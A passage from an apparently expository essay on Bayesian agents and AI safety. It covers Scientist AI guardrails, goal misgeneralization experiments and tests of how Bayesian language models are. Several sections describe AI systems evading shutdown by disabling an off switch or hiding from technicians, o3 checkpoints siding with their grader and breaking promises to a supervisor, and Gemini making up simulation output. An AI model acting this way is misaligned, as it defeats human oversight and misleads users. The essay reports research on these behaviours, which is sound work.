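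One proposed safeguard is a trial period, in which the robot obeys every instruction and checks how well it can predict them. It acts on its own judgment afterwards only if its predictions were good. Carey's counterexample is a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It predicts every instruction perfectly, passes the trial, and then does the bad action every time. He prefers a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the robot's prior and reward function are wrong. People are most likely to need to shut the robot down in those cases, where the Bayesian argument for deference doesn't apply.

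### A predictor without a utility function

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to keep the probabilities and the updating and leave out the maximizing. Their Scientist AI would have two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. In symbols, the probability that a statement $y$ is true in context $x$, given data $D$, is

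$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T),$$

where each $T$ is a theory and $P(T \mid D)$ is its posterior probability. AIXI averages over theories in much the same way, but uses the averages to maximize reward. Scientist AI would only report them, like the robot that gave the chance of a locked door and left the choice of route to someone else.

Its most immediate use would be as a guardrail, which estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Suppose one theory, with a posterior probability of 90%, gives the patch a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure, and another, with a posterior probability of 10%, gives it a 20% chance. The Bayesian average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the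 patch. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would allow it.

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the project, said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The guardrail must therefore be a very capable predictor, which raises the question of whether it could acquire goals of its own.

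### Why its designers expect no goals

In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes the unwanted goals of current AI systems to how they are trained, first to imitate text by people who had goals and then, by trial and error, to get results that earn reward. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, aims to avoid both kinds of training.

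To avoid imitating people, the system would label its training data. Most text would be recorded as a claim that a certain person made, while proofs, measurements and the outputs of programs would be recorded as facts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that many web pages saying the Earth is flat would then teach the system about the people who wrote them, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. Whenever the system explains why someone made a claim, it must also consider whether the claim is true. People can then ask it what is true instead of what a person would say.

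To keep a predictor from learning from the results of its answers, training must never reward or select it for what happens after people use them. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior, which depends only on the prior and the data. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the network starts out random, without coherent goals, and that the posterior it is trained toward has none either, so the danger is that it acquires some during training.

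Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound that danger. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. Sort all possible predictors by how far they are from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one distance among randomly initialized networks, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training,

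$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \cdot R.$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but the bound is useful only if $R$ and $C$ really are small. The authors expect $C$ to be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors. They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

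They call that figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure is still a poor guide, because a network's errors often share a cause. A predictor that never learned to recognize slow manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages without having a hidden goal. If 1% of predictors at some distance from the posterior had that blind spot, $R$ would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly, and that adversarial testing could show that $R$ is too large but couldn't by itself show that $R$ is small.

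Their formal definition of consequence invariance also allows some predictors that steer the outcome. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecasts. The definition requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike. A predictor that pulled the number towards 7 from both sides would break this rule, which would require it to pull equally towards −7. But a predictor that pulled the number towards 0 would satisfy the rule, since 0 is its own mirror image.

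The guarantee also depends on what the data reveal. A perfect Bayesian predictor will approve a dangerous action if nothing in its data suggests the danger. The 2025 paper argues that more computing power makes Scientist AI safer because it brings the system closer to the one correct solution, but computing power can't supply evidence that is missing from the data.

In his November 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that such a system might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie. The 2026 safety case is more careful and acknowledges that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations. It relies on the argument about rare, coordinated errors to cover that possibility.

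Much of the system has not yet been built. The safety case specifies what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and test the core components at scale.

### Who asks the questions

People can still misuse a predictor that has no goals of its own. Someone could ask which of several plans would be most likely to bring down a power grid, and an honest answer would help them do it. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse. To limit it, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and stop public users from asking how an agent, such as an expert chemist, would carry out a task.

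A generator decides which hypotheses the system considers, and a separate estimator judges how probable they are. Fornasiere and colleagues say that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject a misleading argument. But the estimator can't judge a hypothesis that the generator never proposes. If the generator left out the less likely theory about the software patch, the guardrail would report a risk of 0.1% and allow the patch. Such omissions may be rare, since training should reward the generator for finding relevant hypotheses, but a neutral estimator doesn't rule them out.

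### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Suppose people ask the system how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it publishes a low figure, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it publishes a high one, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would each be accurate if published, so accuracy doesn't determine which to publish.

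A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. The 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive, but the answer may be wrong about the real world, where people do read the forecast.

In the 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were published. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the predictor, then looks for a forecast $q$ that would still be right after people had seen it:

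$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, and "do" marks publication as an action whose effects the estimate must take into account. When several forecasts qualify, as with the bank, the scaffold chooses one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. The system as a whole then has a preference about the bank, even if the predictor has none. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the more neutral rule of choosing the least confident forecast. With the bank, though, 5% and 95% are equally confident, so that rule doesn't obviously favour either.

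### Turning the predictor into an agent

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the one with the highest probability. The program adds the part of Bayesian rationality that the predictor lacks, since it maximizes the expected value of a utility function that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the goal is to deliver a parcel, the program will disable its off switch first, as the Bayesian delivery robot did, even though the predictor never misreports a probability.

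*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. That goes too far if it means that the predictor is already an agent. If people decided to do the opposite of whatever its forecasts favoured, an honest predictor would have no reason to change its answers, whereas an agent with a stake in the outcome would change them to get the result it wanted. But this difference protects people only while they use the predictor without a program like the one above.

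In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that he intends to build guardrails first and then an agentic Scientist AI. The agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal includes leaving the off switch alone, any plan that disables it scores 0, so the agent would choose an ordinary delivery instead. As with the designs that forbid certain actions, the designers have to anticipate what the safety goal should cover. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero is researching larger agentic systems built on the predictor, but that the safety case doesn't cover them.

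Searching for the best action also makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose it wrongly rates one harmful plan in 10,000 as safe. If a program considers a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass, and the program will choose one of them if its predicted results are better than those of any safe plan. Bengio recognizes this problem and compares it to people finding prompts that get past a language model's safeguards. Part of his answer is that the predictor would also estimate how much to trust each of its probabilities, so that the agent could reject plans it can't judge reliably. Those estimates would have to be accurate for the plans the search selects, where the predictor is most likely to be wrong.

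## Reinforcement-learning agents that hold no explicit probabilities

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, without needing to record how likely any hypothesis about the world is. They are the reverse of Scientist AI, which would keep a Bayesian agent's probabilities but drop its goal. Some reinforcement-learning agents have competently pursued goals that nobody meant them to have.

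### Learning what actions are worth

The standard example is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ it could take in each situation $s$. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each action, the agent corrects the number:

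$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the situation it is now in, $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves at each step.

Suppose the delivery robot learns this way with $\alpha = 0.1$, and its reward is minus the number of minutes it travels. After an "open" reading, it values route A at −20. It takes A, finds the door open and arrives in 10 minutes. The trip is over, so there is no later reward to add, and the new value is −20 + 0.1 × (−10 + 20) = −19. If the door had been locked, the value would have fallen to −22.

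If the robot keeps trying both routes and gradually shrinks $\alpha$, the value settles at −16, the true average for A after an "open" reading. The robot then picks the same routes as the Bayesian robot, but its table doesn't contain the 0.2 probability that the door is locked. A route that always took 16 minutes would produce the same entry. If the sensor degrades, the robot can adjust only after slow trips.

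So a Q-learner lacks two parts of Bayesian rationality and acquires something like the third. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that, with a complete table and enough exploration, the values converge to the highest expected rewards. DQN replaces the table with a neural network and loses that guarantee.

A robot using the same rule can learn to avoid its off switch. Suppose the reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. The robot already values carrying on in an empty corridor at 0.9, but it values every action at 0 when a technician is in sight. If it carries on in front of the technician, it is shut down and gets no reward, so the value of carrying on there stays at 0. Then the robot happens to hide in the storeroom, the technician leaves, and the corridor is empty again. The value of hiding rises to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, higher than that of any other action with a technician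 in sight, so from then on the robot hides whenever it sees a technician and isn't exploring.

The robot learned to hide from technicians without any concept of an off switch. But it first had to hide by chance, probably in training, where its developers might notice. A robot that could predict the results of its actions might hide the first time it saw a technician.

### The coin and the keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on simple video games with PPO, an algorithm that uses an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to estimate how much reward will follow. The probabilities that the actor outputs are its chances of taking each action, not beliefs about the world.

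| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is always at the right-hand end | the coin can be anywhere within reach | usually ran to the end and ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | the cheese is always in the top right corner | the cheese can be anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | the target is a yellow line | there is a red line and a yellow gem | went for the gem 89% of the time |
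| Keys and chests | chests outnumber keys two to one | keys outnumber chests two to one | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It dodged enemies and obstacles in the test levels as it had in training, so its skill carried over. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper with a similar title, repeated the experiment and reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere.

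In the other game, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and it needs a key for each one. When there were twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. It had come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why this can go undetected in training. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys as well as chests still ends up opening chests, so it scores almost the same as an agent that pursues only chests.

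Langosco's team also tested whether the CoinRun agent was maximizing its own estimate of reward. The agent's critic guides training, but the trained actor doesn't use it. The team made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor reached the wall in 114 cases and ran through it every time. The agent competently pursued "move right" without maximizing the only estimate of value its training had produced.

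There is a Bayesian calculation in the paper, but the researchers do it. To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, they compare how well two kinds of explanation predict an agent's path $\tau$. One averages over the goals $R$ that an agent might be pursuing,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal. The other averages over policies that pursue nothing in particular. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorized its moves and got lost from a new starting point, the figure was 0.07.

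### Are these agents too simple?

Thorstad objects that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment needed for a catastrophe. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. He also gave GPT-4o the keys problem, and it replied that hoarding keys would be a mistake because only chests earn points.

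He is right that nobody can extrapolate from a maze to human extinction. The experiments also support his view that broad training helps, since moving the coin in a few training levels helped so much. But CoinRun's program-generated levels already varied in obstacles and layout, and that variety didn't help until it included levels where the coin wasn't at the end. Broad training removes a mistaken goal only if pursuing that goal lowers the agent's score somewhere in training.

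### Models that side with their grader

A model can earn high scores in every training task by pursuing one mistaken goal, the approval of the grader, which is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Unlike AIXI, a trained model would have to acquire this goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A system can exploit its reward without being reward-seeking. For example, a well-known boat-racing agent gained reward by spinning but had no concept of a reward model, as *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) points out.

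A reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. If each copy writes code the way the grader prefers in its documents, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'.

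They tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to increase its capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

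Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
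|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

This weakens Thorstad's reply, because o3 is not a simple system. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and broke its promise. Still, using a forbidden editing tool is far less serious than disempowering humanity. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) also tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

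When the late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about reward changed, its behaviour changed too, as an expected-reward maximizer's would. But those beliefs didn't have to change by Bayes' rule. The researchers used training to instil their invented claims, partly because they expected the model to disbelieve some of them if it read them in a prompt.

### How training spreads a habit

Reinforcement learning makes some ways of behaving more common and others rarer. In a simple model of this, a strategy $k$ with share $p(k)$ grows according to a factor $w(k)$, which is larger the more reward the strategy earns:

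$$p_{\text{new}}(k) = \frac{p(k)\,w(k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,w(j)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with reward in place of the probability of the evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes training as selection among patterns of thought and notes that this resembles updating a prior. But the process favours strategies that earn reward, whether or not the beliefs behind them are true. The training procedure does the updating, and the trained model need not update in this way itself.

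Suppose a model can handle a task either by a habit specific to that task or by working out what the grader rewards, and the habit starts with 1,000 times the weight. Each round of training doubles the weight of any strategy that works. After 20 rounds on one task, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly over ten tasks, each habit's weight doubles only twice. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, so its weight doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times that of any one habit.

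*Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominate however rare it was at the start. If real training behaves similarly, variety removes goals like "move right", which fail on some tasks, but favours the goal of pleasing the grader, which works on all of them.

Researchers have begun to check such models against real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The Beam model's developers fitted one constant of a selection equation to a single run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.79 between the equation's predicted reward gains and the actual gains across 318 runs.

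A trait may spread during training without earning reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple policy whose reward depended on the quality of its actions. A trait correlated with high quality became more common during training, and one correlated with poor quality became less common. A harmful goal could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany useful skills.

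### Memory that works like Bayes' rule

The CoinRun agent had no memory, so it couldn't gather evidence during a game. When an agent has to learn within each task, training rewards it for using evidence well, which can produce Bayesian-like behavior that nobody programmed.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on many 20-step tasks. In one task, the agent chooses between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Training draws each probability at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a machine has paid out on three of its first four pulls, a Bayesian with that prior gives it a (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3 chance of paying out next time. The network doesn't contain this formula. But in training, machines that pay out on three of their first four pulls also pay out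 on the next pull two-thirds of the time, so a network that collects as much reward as possible has to choose as if it had calculated this probability.

Across ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, the trained networks' results were almost indistinguishable from those of exact Bayesian solutions. In the slot-machine tasks, a Bayesian player only has to remember each machine's wins and losses. Mikulik's team trained a second network to translate between that record and the first network's memory, and the translated memories led to similar outputs. The match in behaviour is much stronger evidence than the match between memories, which is weak evidence alone because untrained networks often matched about as well.

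The result holds only if the network has enough memory, its training comes close to the best possible score, and the new tasks come from the same mix as the training tasks. The experiments also covered only tasks simple enough for researchers to calculate the exact answer. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) shows that different training can make agents sensitive to risk and to their own ignorance in ways that a Bayes-optimal agent isn't.

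Bayes-optimal learning doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization either. The network's prior is, in effect, how often each kind of task came up in training. The coin was at the right-hand end in every CoinRun training level, so an agent with the ideal prior for those levels would be certain that the coin is always there. It would give a coin in the middle probability zero, just as the robot that began certain the door was open gave probability zero to the door being locked.

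### A world model without the axioms

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of goals without having learned how its environment works. The theorem applies to any training method or network design. It doesn't assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or Savage's, which Richens and colleagues say current agents don't satisfy.

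What it does assume is a finite environment that the agent observes completely, with fixed probabilities, at least two actions, and some way to get from every state to every other. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, and its policy isn't random. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

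$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The delivery robot's choices can reveal a probability even if it has never calculated one. Suppose it must make 100 trips and commit at the start to one of two ways to succeed, either finding the door locked at most $k$ times or finding it locked more than $k$ times. If the door is locked on a fifth of trips, a competent robot commits to "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and to "at most $k$" once $k$ reaches about 20. Dividing the value of $k$ at which its choice changes by the 100 trips gives a probability of about 0.2.

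For $P = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem limits the error to 0.20 when $n$ is 10 and to 0.06 when $n$ is 100. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. An agent that can achieve only immediate goals needs no model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a rough estimate from its policy. The theorem also doesn't cover a Q-learner trained on one reward, because such a learner can't take instructions. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates were still good for agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

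Having a world model isn't the same as Bayesian updating. The theorem's environment never changes, so an agent could satisfy it with a fixed policy learned in training, without updating afterwards. The robot that is certain the door is open updates perfectly but has a bad model. The theorem does imply that an observer can recover probabilities from the agent's choices, and Mikulik's experiments are evidence of updating in agents that must learn during a task. Neither result implies that the agent has a particular final goal, and Richens and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

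The argument about the off switch may not depend on whether the agent plans. Suppose the robot is instructed only to deliver the parcel. If it carries on as usual, it has no chance of success because the technician will switch it off for good, but if it hides, it has a 95% chance. Any robot that meets the competence condition with $\delta$ below 1 must avoid the switch-off, however it works internally. The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, since it requires a way back from every state, but the condition still makes sense without the theorem. A developer who trained a robot to meet the condition for every delivery, including those where a technician would switch it off, would be training it to evade technicians.

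## How closely language models follow Bayes' rule and expected utility

A robot that hides from every technician could be using a lookup table or Bayes' rule, and we can't determine which from a theorem about competence. Researchers have gathered direct evidence on language models by measuring how consistent the models' beliefs and preferences are and, separately, how capable the models are.

The nonprofit METR tests AI models, mostly on software tasks, and estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains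 that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model could reach 27 hours while holding beliefs that contradict each other, as long as the contradictions rarely spoiled the work.

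### Betting against a model's forecasts

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books, sets of bets on which a model would lose money whatever happened. They took questions about politics, markets and technology from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and added variants whose answers must be logically consistent. The table shows three contradictions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate conversation.

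| Rule | One forecast | Another forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |
| A narrower event is never likelier than a broader one | Nvidia's shares close below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | They close below $140 on some day in 2026: 90% |
| Rewording a question changes nothing | At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

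The two Taiwan forecasts add up to 1.23, so a bookmaker could make a sure 0.23 by selling the model a ticket on each.

Gemini, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B were each tested on ten scenarios per rule. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. When the questions were asked one after another in a single conversation, Gemini contradicted itself in only three of its 30 scenarios, and Gemma in one.

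Part of the difference may be noise. Filbry and colleagues sampled each answer with some randomness and counted every contradiction, however small, so a model that answered 35% in one conversation and 36% in the next would fail the rewording test. But their published examples include much larger gaps.

How coherent a model looks also depends on what we count as the agent. A company runs huge numbers of conversations with one model at once, and those conversations don't share a set of beliefs. Someone with access to many of them could exploit the differences. An agent that does a whole job in one conversation can see its earlier answers, and on these tests that made the two newer models nearly coherent.

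### Learning from evidence

A model's forecasts can obey the rules of probability even if it updates badly on evidence, so Filbry and colleagues also tested updating. They used 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The game is too open-ended to have a single correct set of probabilities, so they derived a set for comparison from each model's own judgments. They asked the model how likely each answer was for each candidate animal, combined these likelihoods by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the model's beliefs after it had seen all the answers together.

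Their other game, ProteinWorld, does have correct probabilities. Each of its five worlds contains eight types of protein and six experiments, all with invented names, so that a model can't rely on memory. The model receives a prior, the exact statistics of every protein and experiment, and the results so far. It then has to give the probability of each type. The researchers scored the model's probabilities $q$ against the correct ones $p$ with the KL divergence,

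$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ runs over the types of protein. The score is 0 for a perfect match and very large if the model has ruled out something that the evidence still supports.

In a small example with four proteins, one experiment favoured one protein over the only other plausible candidate by about 29 to 1. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the two proteins probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357, odds of less than 2 to 1, for a divergence of about 0.32 from the correct answer. With reasoning switched on, it worked through the arithmetic and gave the correct probabilities, 0.967 and 0.033.

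The full experiments showed the same pattern. None of the five models that answered without reasoning updated accurately in either game. By the end, each gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian player did, and in 20 Questions the weakest almost never identified the animal. The ideal player also chose its own questions and experiments, so the gap partly reflects the models' worse choices. Reasoning almost eliminated the errors in ProteinWorld, where Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player throughout. The remaining mistakes there were arithmetic errors or answers that ran out of space, and the models often wrote thousands of words rechecking a result that was already right. In 20 Questions, reasoning kept Gemma's beliefs mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

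A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer, so a player has to estimate it by simulation. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities in one such case.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning alone | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
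| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins whose combined probability should have been 0.42. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero, so it could not have corrected this mistake by updating. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and matched the ideal player across the whole set of runs.

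In that last case the Bayesian calculation happens in a program that the model wrote, not in the neural network. This makes little difference to predictions about the whole system's behavior, as long as the model writes the program when it is needed. It matters more for the many small judgments in a long task that neither people nor the model would check with code.

### Size, long games and repeated answers

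Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, studied those unaided judgments in models that had learned only to predict text. One of their examples is a speaker whose favourite author might be Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and who then says "I prefer reading social observers." For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

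$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}.$$

The left side is how far the model's odds moved, and the right side is how far they should have moved, given how likely the model thinks an admirer of each author is to make that remark. The researchers computed both sides for 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and earlier conversation. The correlation between the two sides is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

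The coefficient rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and across all the models it correlated closely with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the 2023 measure, which was based on the size of errors, penalized models for making more confident predictions.

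However, a model that always moved the log odds exactly half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Every model in the study updated too little. For the largest Qwen model, the average slope was 0.48, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by about three. That model also moved the odds in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tracked the same coefficient over the course of games in which a player has to work out something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card. They trained probes, simple statistical models that predict the hidden fact from the network's internal activity. The probes' predictions were usually more accurate than the language models' own answers. They were also fairly Bayesian at first, but in simple two-choice games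 their coefficient fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round. In a version of poker and in The Chameleon, a game about finding the player who doesn't know a secret word, the same drop took only three turns. In the two-choice games, Llama 3.1 70B at first updated by about the right amount but later responded too weakly to new evidence.

The models also made poor use of the information they had. In about 95% of the two-choice games, playing the best reply to the probe's reading would have earned more than the models' own play. Llama's play was only about a third of the way from random to the best possible. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so it shows what information the network contains, but the network may not use that information to choose its moves. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, which had helped so much in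 ProteinWorld.

Another test uses no outside evidence. It checks whether an agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, as a Bayesian's must. This condition is called the martingale property. Before its sensor reading, the delivery robot assigns a 0.5 probability to the door being locked. Afterwards it will assign either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal likelihood, so the average is 0.5. If the expected average were 0.6, the robot should already assign 0.6.

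Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question again and again, with its earlier answers in view. Let $p_n$ be its probabilities for the next answer after $n$ answers. The condition is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{n+k}\mid \text{the first } n \text{ answers}\,]=p_n.$$

On a question from a common-sense test, the model's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues also reduced drift through further training, without making the model less accurate. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove that it holds. They also don't show that the model is right, since a model that always gave the same wrong answer would have stable averages too.

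### Utilities fitted to choices

Measuring preferences requires a way to recover utilities from choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then assumed that each outcome has an average utility $\mu$, that the utility varies around this average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the model picks whichever outcome is higher at the time:

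$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average $\mu$ is 1 for $x$ and 0 for the other option, and both standard deviations $\sigma$ are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. A computer searches for the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that best match the observed choices.

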